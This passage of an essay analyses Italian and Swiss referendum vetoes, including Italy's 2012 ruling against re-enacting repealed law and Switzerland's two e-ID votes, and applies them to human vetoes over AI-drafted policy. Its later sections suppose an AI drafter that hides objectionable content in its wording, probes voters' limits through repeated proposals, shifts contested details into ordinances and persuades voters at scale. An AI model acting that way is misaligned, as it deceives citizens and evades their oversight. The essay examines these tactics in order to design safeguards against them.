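The 1987 vote removed rules that let people sue a judge only for deliberate wrongdoing or for refusing to act, and only with the justice minister's permission. The law of April 1988 added gross negligence as a ground but made the state the defendant. The state could then recover some of the money from the judge, normally no more than a third of a year's salary. Ferri writes in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore* that many people thought this law did not respect the result. Whether it did depends on what Yes voters wanted. The law improved victims' chances of compensation but did little to make judges pay for their mistakes, and nobody knows how many Yes voters wanted each.

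The new agriculture ministry is the clearest case of parliament replacing a repealed rule with a similar one under another name. Regional councils had requested the repeal because they thought farming was a matter for the regions, and about 70% of voters backed it. The government could answer that somebody had to represent Italy in negotiations over the EU's farm policy, and the December law did transfer some powers to the regions. The regional councils were not satisfied and forced a second vote in June 1997. About two thirds of voters chose Yes, but turnout fell short of the quorum, so the ministry survived.

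Parties lost their annual grants in 1993, when more than 90% of voters chose to repeal them, but they still received public money for election campaigns under rules that parliament rewrote that December. These payments were called reimbursements, though they did not depend on what a party had spent. Italy's Court of Auditors later calculated that parties received about €2.25 billion for the elections from 1994 to 2008 and documented about €580 million in spending. A law of January 1997 also brought back public support outside campaigns. Ferri describes the law as a real change because it relied on voluntary contributions, but says it restored public funding through the income tax. Parliament did not decide to phase out direct funding until 2014.

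### Judgment 199 of 2012

In 1990 Italy's Constitutional Court stated that parliament could not revive, even temporarily, the rules on judges that voters had repealed in 1987. In 1993 it added that parliament could correct or complete the law that remained after a repeal, provided it did not restore the repealed rules "formally or in substance". According to Ferri, the Court did not strike down a law for restoring repealed rules until 2012.

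The case arose from a vote held on the same days as the nuclear one. Article 23-bis of a 2008 law had generally required local councils to open services such as water, waste collection and buses to private firms, and let them use their own companies only in exceptional cases. EU law is less strict and lets a council use a company it fully owns and controls, if that company works mainly for the council. After voters repealed Article 23-bis, the EU rules remained in force.

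The President's decree declaring the repeal appeared in July 2011. On 13 August, during the financial crisis, the government issued new rules whose title described them as an adaptation to the referendum. They exempted water but otherwise limited council-run services even more than before. Councils could award a service directly to their own company only if it was worth less than €900,000 a year, a ceiling later reduced to €200,000. The first seven paragraphs of the new rules repeated an article of the old implementing regulation word for word.

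Six regions challenged the new rules in the Constitutional Court. The government replied that the Court had never defined the ban on re-enactment, that the repeal had left a gap in the law, and that the new rules respected the vote by excluding water. It also claimed that the new law had a different purpose, which was to let several firms compete in providing a service, whereas the old law had made firms compete for the right to run it.

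In *Sentenza 199/2012* (2012), the Corte costituzionale struck down the new rules. It applied its 1978 test for laws passed before a vote and found that parliament had changed neither the guiding principles nor the essential content. Exempting water was not enough, because the referendum question had covered almost all local services. According to Marotta (2012), local authorities could once again choose between running services themselves and contracting them out.

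#### What is barred, and for how long

After a repeal vote, parliament may pass any law on the subject except one that restores the repealed rules, in wording or in substance. It doesn't have to carry out any programme the promoters had in mind.

The Court held that parliament may not cancel the result of a repeal vote unless the "political framework" or the factual circumstances have changed enough to justify it. It did not set a fixed period for this ban. In this case, only 23 days had passed between the publication of the result and the new rules, and nothing relevant had changed.

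Ferri takes a change in the political framework to mean a general election. The Court's judgment gives limited support to the view that a new government alone is not enough. The Court found no change in the political framework even though Mario Monti had replaced Berlusconi as prime minister in November 2011, and it examined the text as amended under Monti. But it measured the 23 days to the original decree, which Berlusconi's government had issued only two months after the vote. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what a new government could have done a year later.

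An election is still a sensible dividing line, because voters can consider parties' plans when choosing the new parliament. Ferri adds that even after an election, restoring a repealed rule may be politically unwise if the winning parties never mentioned it in their programmes. On his reading, the 1997 law on party funding would probably have been safe, since Italians had elected two new parliaments after the repeal. The new agriculture ministry would have been more exposed, because the parliament sitting at the time of the vote created it.

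The meaning of "a change of circumstances" is even less certain. Ferri's examples include an unexpected economic shock and a scientific discovery. Judges would have to guess whether voters would now decide differently, without knowing why they voted Yes.

#### Who can bring a case

The promoters of a referendum cannot directly challenge the re-enactment of a repealed law. They count as holders of a constitutional power while their request is pending, but lose that status once the vote is over. The Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by the promoters of the party funding referendum on this ground in 1997.

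A region can challenge the new law only if it also affects the region's own powers. This was possible in 2012 because regions regulate local services, so the repeal had widened their powers and the new rules narrowed them again. Otherwise, a judge has to refer the law to the Constitutional Court during a lawsuit in which it applies. A firm whose contract depends on the law can easily end up in such a lawsuit, but a citizen who objects to public money for parties would find it much harder. The ban is therefore hardest to enforce where parliament has the strongest interest in ignoring the result.

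The ban also does little to prevent changes made by bodies other than parliament. On a second question in June 2011, voters removed the guaranteed return on capital from water charges. The promoters put this return at 7% of the bill. In December 2012 the national energy regulator introduced a method that let companies recover the cost of financing their investments. Campaigners considered this the same return under another name, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld the method in 2017.

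#### Whether a repeal should bind parliament at all

Critics of the judgment argue that it gives a popular vote more weight than an act of parliament, without any basis in the Constitution. Blando similarly doubts the view, common among Italian lawyers, that a referendum also gives later legislators a direction to follow. He thinks the view relies on a mythical idea of direct democracy.

Judgment 199's ban on restoring a repealed rule is easier to defend than a duty to legislate in the direction voters indicated, because judges need only compare two texts to apply the ban. Without it, parliament could restore a rule within weeks, and opponents would need another 500,000 signatures, another admissibility review and another majority turnout to remove it.

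Ferri, who broadly approves of the judgment, sees an inconsistency in the case law. The Court forbids parliament to restore a rule after a vote but lets it avoid the vote by changing the rule first, and parliament can then change it back. He concludes that consistency would require the Court to stop parliament from changing a challenged law before the vote. But that would also prevent real concessions, such as the one on contractors' liability in 2017. A narrower remedy would be to treat a repeal that cancels a referendum as if voters had approved it, so that parliament could not then restore the rule.

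### What a result says about voters' reasons

When the government exempted water in 2011, it was guessing why people had voted Yes. The guess had some basis, because the promoters had campaigned for "public water" and their logo did not mention other local services such as buses or waste collection. In *Referendum sull'acqua*, Sileoni (2012) accuses the promoters of misleading voters about a question that covered all local services. Ferri agrees that voters may not have understood its full effect, and adds that the two questions connected with water probably affected each other's results.

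The Court nevertheless relied on the text of the question rather than the campaign. This prevents parliament from using a convenient account of the voters' motives to justify restoring parts of the repealed law, but the ban can also protect a result that many voters did not intend. Some may have wanted private firms to compete for bus routes but could not express that in a vote that combined buses with water.

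### The two Swiss votes on electronic identity

The Swiss parliament can pass an ordinary law again after voters have rejected it, even word for word. Opponents can demand a referendum on the new act, whether it repeats the old text or tries to meet the voters' objection, so they don't need a ban on re-enactment.

In September 2019, the Swiss parliament passed a law on electronic identity, a digital equivalent of the identity card. Private companies would have issued the digital identities under state supervision, and the government would have confirmed each person's details. Digital rights groups organised a referendum, and on 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected the law, with majorities against it in every canton.

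A No vote does not show whether a voter wants no electronic identity or a different one. Politicians quickly concluded that the problem was the private companies, and three days after the vote, members of all six groups in parliament submitted identical motions calling for a state-run system. Some evidence supports their reading. The opponents' campaign had concentrated on the companies, and surveys after the vote found distrust of private issuers and worries about data protection, although such surveys are only a rough guide to how people decided.

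To test its interpretation of the vote before drafting a new law, the government published a discussion paper in autumn 2021 with three possible levels of ambition and invited comments. It then sent a draft law out for formal consultation in 2022. Under the new law, the state issues the electronic identity free of charge, having one is voluntary, and the data stay on the holder's phone. Holders can prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. Parliament passed the law by large majorities in December 2024, with support from many organisations that had fought the first version.

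Other opponents collected enough signatures to force another vote. Some had taken part in the protests against pandemic policy, and many feared surveillance or expected that a voluntary electronic identity would gradually become necessary for ordinary services. Moving the system from companies to the state did not reassure people who distrusted the state. On 28 September 2025, voters approved the law with 50.4% of the vote, a margin of about 21,000 votes.

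The Yes share had risen by about 15 percentage points, from 35.6%. If the same people voted both times and everyone who voted Yes in 2021 did so again, fewer than one in four of the earlier No voters switched. The true share may be higher, because some people who had accepted the private system probably rejected the public one. Trust in the authorities may also have fallen during the pandemic, which would have reduced support for any version. Still, private issuers appear to have been the decisive objection for only a minority of those who voted No in 2021. Winning them over was just enough for a majority, because the redraft also kept most of the original supporters.

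## What the record suggests for a human veto over AI-drafted policy

Swiss and Italian voters have used their vetoes against laws that officials and politicians wrote. Their record gives some idea of how much influence people would have if AI systems wrote the laws and people could accept or reject each one but not change its wording.

### AI drafting so far

No government is known to have fully handed lawmaking to AI systems, but several use them to write parts of their rules.

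The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI platform that is to track the economic and social effects of laws and recommend changes. Lawmaking is forecast to become up to 70% faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The following month officials presented the platform to more than 120 government leaders and experts, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The lawyer Al Ahdal (2025), in *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, expects people to keep overseeing the process, but the country has no referendum in which citizens could reject the results.

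Members of Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used an AI platform whose model was built on more than 800,000 legal acts to help draft a bill with over 120 amendments on children's online safety, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. The platform is still a pilot, and the members reviewed and refined all of its proposals before sending the bill to the government, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. In Canada, Alberta officials reportedly used AI to write the first draft of a law on whisky, which the minister considered a suitable test because no lives depended on it. Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2* also mentions that the Italian Senate has used AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters.

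In the United States, AI drafting has gone furthest in the agencies that write detailed regulations. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could produce a proposed rule within minutes. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days and said the rules needed only to be "good enough", according to ProPublica. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not published. Two federal technology officials doubted the claim that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing. According to Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

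Congressional staff use chatbots too. According to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, the rules of Congress allow AI to help draft a bill but require people to review the final text. Most of the staff who spoke to the Washington Post did not know those rules. One member submitted an amendment whose summary still contained a line from a chatbot conversation.

In all these cases officials choose the subject and can rewrite the text, so they have much more than a veto. But Ascher warns that review can become a formality when staff receive more text than they can evaluate. An official that overloaded can do little more than approve or refuse each draft, which is roughly what a voter does in a referendum.

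### The argument from anticipation

Neidhart argued that Swiss drafters who expect a rejection change the draft first. A veto might restrain an AI drafter in the same way, even if people seldom used it. This argument depends on six premises.

1. A rejection costs the drafter something.
2. The drafter can predict what people would reject.
3. Somebody notices an objectionable draft and can trigger a vote.
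4. The drafter has no way around the veto.
5. A rejection lasts.
6. People can live with the law that remains after a No.

Neidhart and Moser wrote about human legislators, so applying their reasoning to AI systems is an extrapolation. The calculations below are also extrapolations, because they combine Moser's model and the Swiss figures with assumptions about AI.

### What a rejection would cost

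Swiss parties learned to seek broad majorities partly because referendum defeats were damaging, but the governing parties of the 1930s accepted such defeats rather than share power with the Social Democrats.

AI drafting reduces the work lost when a policy is rejected. The Department of Transportation's general counsel thought a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and saving that little work is no reason to moderate a policy. But a rejection still causes delay and the loss of the policy itself. In Moser's model these are the only losses from a rejection, and they are enough to make parliament moderate its bill. The premise therefore holds as long as somebody who directs the drafting wants the policy in force.

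It is less secure if a system drafts under standing instructions and no minister cares much about any single text. Rejection would then matter only if the system's builders had made acceptance one of its goals. But such a system could gain acceptance either by meeting people's objections or by using wording that hides what they would object to.

### A drafter that predicts voters too well

Swiss governments predict voters imperfectly, as the narrow result on the redrafted electronic identity law showed. A drafter with better forecasts would lose fewer referendums, but Moser's model suggests that voters would not gain from this.

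In this example, the current law is at 30 on his scale and parliament wants 80. The middle voter's preferred value is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 60, and a challenge takes opponents no money or effort. The table shows the average distance between the result and what she wants.

| Situation | Average result | Average distance from the middle voter's wish |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 80 | 35 |
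| Veto, and parliament has to guess her wish | 45 | 7.5 |
| Veto, and parliament knows her wish exactly | 59 | 14 |
| The old law simply stays | 30 | 15 |

When parliament has to guess what the middle voter wants, it passes a bill at 60. Voters reject the bill half the time, but when it survives, she is clearly better off. When parliament knows what she wants, it passes the most extreme bill she will accept, so opponents never force a vote and she ends up hardly better off than if nothing had changed. The veto still protects her from a law at 80, but most of what she gained beyond that came from the drafter's uncertainty about what she wanted.

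This applies only if the drafter's goals differ from what voters want. A drafter whose goal was to give voters what they wanted would use the same forecasts to pass 45 when they wanted 45. Better prediction therefore makes the drafter's goals matter more, and the veto is a poor substitute for getting those goals right. Better prediction would also make the voting record less informative, because a record with no defeats could come from either kind of drafter.

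### Who would notice a bad draft

In Switzerland, a small number of associations and parties do most of the monitoring of new acts. They had 936 acts to watch between 2007 and 2023, or about 234 in each four-year term, so on an average day around 16 were within the 100-day period for challenging them. If AI drafting multiplied the number of acts by ten, around 160 would be open to challenge at once.

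If ten times as many acts were open to challenge and opponents still challenged 5.6% of them, voters would face about 130 optional referendums per term instead of 13. Studies of ballots with many questions suggest that voters would think less about each one. If opponents could still run only 13 signature drives per term, they would challenge about one act in 180, and a drafter could reasonably ignore the risk for most bills.

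A tenfold increase in statutes is unlikely soon, because drafting is seldom what delays them. Consultation and negotiation take longer, and a parliament can debate only so many bills. The lawyers who check bills for the US House of Representatives are already short of time. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that their office prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Most of that volume probably has little to do with AI. But one person who has advised the office said that its lawyers now need longer to repair AI-drafted bills than to write them from scratch.

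A flood of AI-drafted measures is more likely to come from regulations than from statutes, since an agency can issue regulations without a parliamentary vote. The general counsel at the Department of Transportation spoke of "flooding the zone". Ascher proposes that agencies generate no more text than humans can review. A popular veto could follow the same principle by limiting how many measures are open to challenge at one time.

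People may also not know which texts AI systems wrote. Bridget Dooling, an administrative lawyer, points out that US agencies do not acknowledge AI use in particular rules and that nobody can reliably detect it, so opponents cannot tell which rules to challenge in court on that ground (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). This is less of a problem for a popular veto, because voters can reject a law for what it does without knowing who wrote it. Disclosure would mainly help watchdogs decide which laws to examine.

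The groups that check bills may also come to rely on AI. Suppose three associations examine a bill, and each has a 20% chance of missing a harmful clause. If they work independently, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all trust the same AI system, and it also has a 20% chance of missing the clause, all three miss it 20% of the time. The danger is greater if the government used that system to draft the bill, because a blind spot in the drafting would probably recur in the review. Swiss business federations and unions now check bills with separate staffs who have different interests, and a shared tool could unintentionally erode that advantage.

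### AI help for the people holding the veto

The same tools could also strengthen the veto. Most Swiss interest groups reply to only one consultation in several years, probably in part because they lack the specialists to read long drafts. A tenants' group that could use AI to search every new bill for clauses on rent would no longer depend on a larger organisation to point them out.

Current systems may not be accurate enough for some of this work. The US Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1. Those standards may well be stricter than a voter needs, so the share that would mislead a voter on something important could be much smaller than 97%. Still, a voter who relied on such a summary instead of the official booklet would be taking a risk.

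Ascher suggests that agencies avoid AI output that takes as much effort to verify as the original task. A lawyer can easily check whether an AI system has read one court decision correctly, but not whether a rule fits every relevant precedent, as the system claims. By extension, voters should be able to trust AI warnings more than AI reassurance. They can check a warning that clause 14 lets landlords raise rents without notice by reading that clause, but to check an assurance that a bill of 87 articles contains nothing harmful to tenants, they would have to read all 87.

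### Persuasion during the campaign

AI systems could also take part in the campaign. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the subjects and prepared for about eight hours.

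The AI systems' advantage came from how much they said. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with the unrestricted systems contained about 37 checkable claims each, compared with 12 under the restriction. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

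This is a serious problem for referendums because it weakens the assumption that voters reject a bad law once someone explains it to them. Small effects can also decide a vote. Switzerland's 2025 electronic identity law passed by about 21,000 votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 10,500 people had changed sides.

The experiment is not a reliable forecast, though. Participants were paid and typically chatted for 14 minutes, and few voters would talk with a campaign for that long. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A referendum campaign lasts weeks, so the effect on polling day would probably lie between the immediate and later figures.

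Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could help whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that build them, which could decide what positions their models argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups against richer rivals. In the Swiss campaign on arms exports, the Yes side budgeted about five times as much as the No side, so a campaign in the No side's position might gain from cheap persuasion. But a company that supplied both the government's drafting system and the assistant voters consult about the drafted law would have influence over both the draft and the vote, and neither country wrote its referendum rules with such a company in mind.

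### Routes around the veto and repeated attempts

The Swiss record, from the urgent decrees of the 1930s to today's ordinances, suggests that a drafter can get around the veto. The nearest US counterpart of ordinances is agency regulations, where American officials have adopted AI drafting most eagerly. A veto that covered only statutes would therefore miss much of the existing AI-drafted policy, and a drafter that had learned what voters reject could move the contested details into an ordinance.

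Faster drafting might weaken the case for emergency powers. If an ordinary bill takes a day to write, a government has more time left to wait for a vote. But faster drafting could also make the veto look like the main obstacle. The 100-day referendum period is about 6% of the 51 months that the average Swiss federal decision took in the late 1990s. If everything else took two months, the referendum period would be more than 60% of the total, and governments would press harder to shorten it.

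A rejection may also not last. The Swiss parliament can pass a rejected law again immediately, although opponents can challenge it again. The Italian government brought back most of the repealed limits on local services within two months. AI drafting would make such attempts easier without reducing the cost of a signature drive.

Repeated attempts would also let the drafter find out what voters will accept. Suppose the middle voter will accept nothing above 60, but the drafter cannot predict this. It proposes 80 and loses, loses again at 75, 70 and 65, and wins at 60, which it would have proposed at the start with perfect prediction. Voters could resist by rejecting acceptable bills in the hope of a better one, but millions of people can hardly coordinate this. The drafter's ability to find the limit by trial and error is a reason to restrict new attempts, separate from respect for the earlier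 vote.

When Swiss voters reject a new law, the old rules continue, which is usually tolerable. The result is less reliably tolerable in Italy, where a repeal can leave a gap in the law. Rapid change could make the old rules worse in any country. In Moser's model, the more voters dislike the current law, the more extreme a bill they will accept. If AI transforms a labour market or a weapon within a few years, laws written before the change may no longer match what people want, and voters would then accept almost any replacement. A drafter could deliberately create the same effect by giving every law an expiry date.

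### Would the state still need to listen?

All of this assumes that the government obeys a No vote. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments will keep responding to people if AI makes people unnecessary. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because states need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. They compare that future with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

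If AI systems came to do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. If they also ran the police and the administration, fewer people would be able to refuse an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to write it and even what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-written law could become too complicated for people to deal with unaided.

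A popular veto appears to answer part of this worry, because it makes the government depend on people by law where it no longer depends on them economically. A Swiss government that wants a law must either win a majority or satisfy those who could demand a vote, whether or not it needs their labour or taxes. The best example is the government seat that the Radicals gave up in 1891.

The veto's weakness is that a legal dependence lasts only as long as someone enforces it. The Swiss government kept its full powers for years after both world wars. When voters narrowly won the initiative of 1949, parliament complied, presumably because politicians expected to face those voters again and because officials and judges would have treated defiance as illegal. Kulveit and colleagues expect these human ties to weaken, and the veto could not replace them because it depends on them. While they lasted,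 it could make neglect more visible and politically riskier.

A veto also does nothing where no new law is needed. Under existing law, companies can replace workers with AI systems and officials can take advice from those systems. Voters who wanted to slow this down could use the veto to reject a law that encouraged it, but they would need something like the Swiss popular initiative to demand a law that restrained it.

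Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, but doubt whether giving citizens direct control would serve them better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture, including those that AI systems produce. The persuasion experiments make that concern more concrete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like the gradual scenario take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

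### Questions for anyone designing such a veto

If the number of signatures needed to demand a vote is fixed, opponents can challenge a smaller share of laws as the number of laws grows. Lowering the requirement restores the threat of a referendum but puts more laws on the ballot. Limiting the number of laws would avoid both problems, and the burden would fall on the government.

A turnout quorum looks riskier with AI than without it. In 1995, Italians who voted to keep the rule on union dues helped to repeal it, because their votes brought turnout above the quorum. With good AI forecasts of turnout, a law's defenders would know when to abstain and would make that mistake less often.

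Any veto also needs some exception for emergencies, so it matters who can declare an emergency and when it ends. Swiss experience suggests that a fixed expiry date is better than relying on the government to return its powers. The expiry date would work better if the rules also barred a series of short measures on the same subject.

Somebody has to decide what goes into a single question, and Italy's single-subject rule binds only the citizens who request a repeal. Hessami's results suggest that combining several subjects in one law can increase support for it, up to a point. An AI system that aimed for acceptance might find such combinations quickly, so there is a case for applying the rule to the drafter.

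Protection against re-enactment depends on who can enforce it. Italy's ban covers new laws that copy the repealed one "in substance", which matters when an AI system can reword a law in seconds. But the promoters of a successful repeal cannot challenge such a law in the Constitutional Court themselves. Giving them that right would have few drawbacks. It is harder to decide how long a No vote should bind a government that claims circumstances have changed, because the claim will often be true if AI develops quickly.
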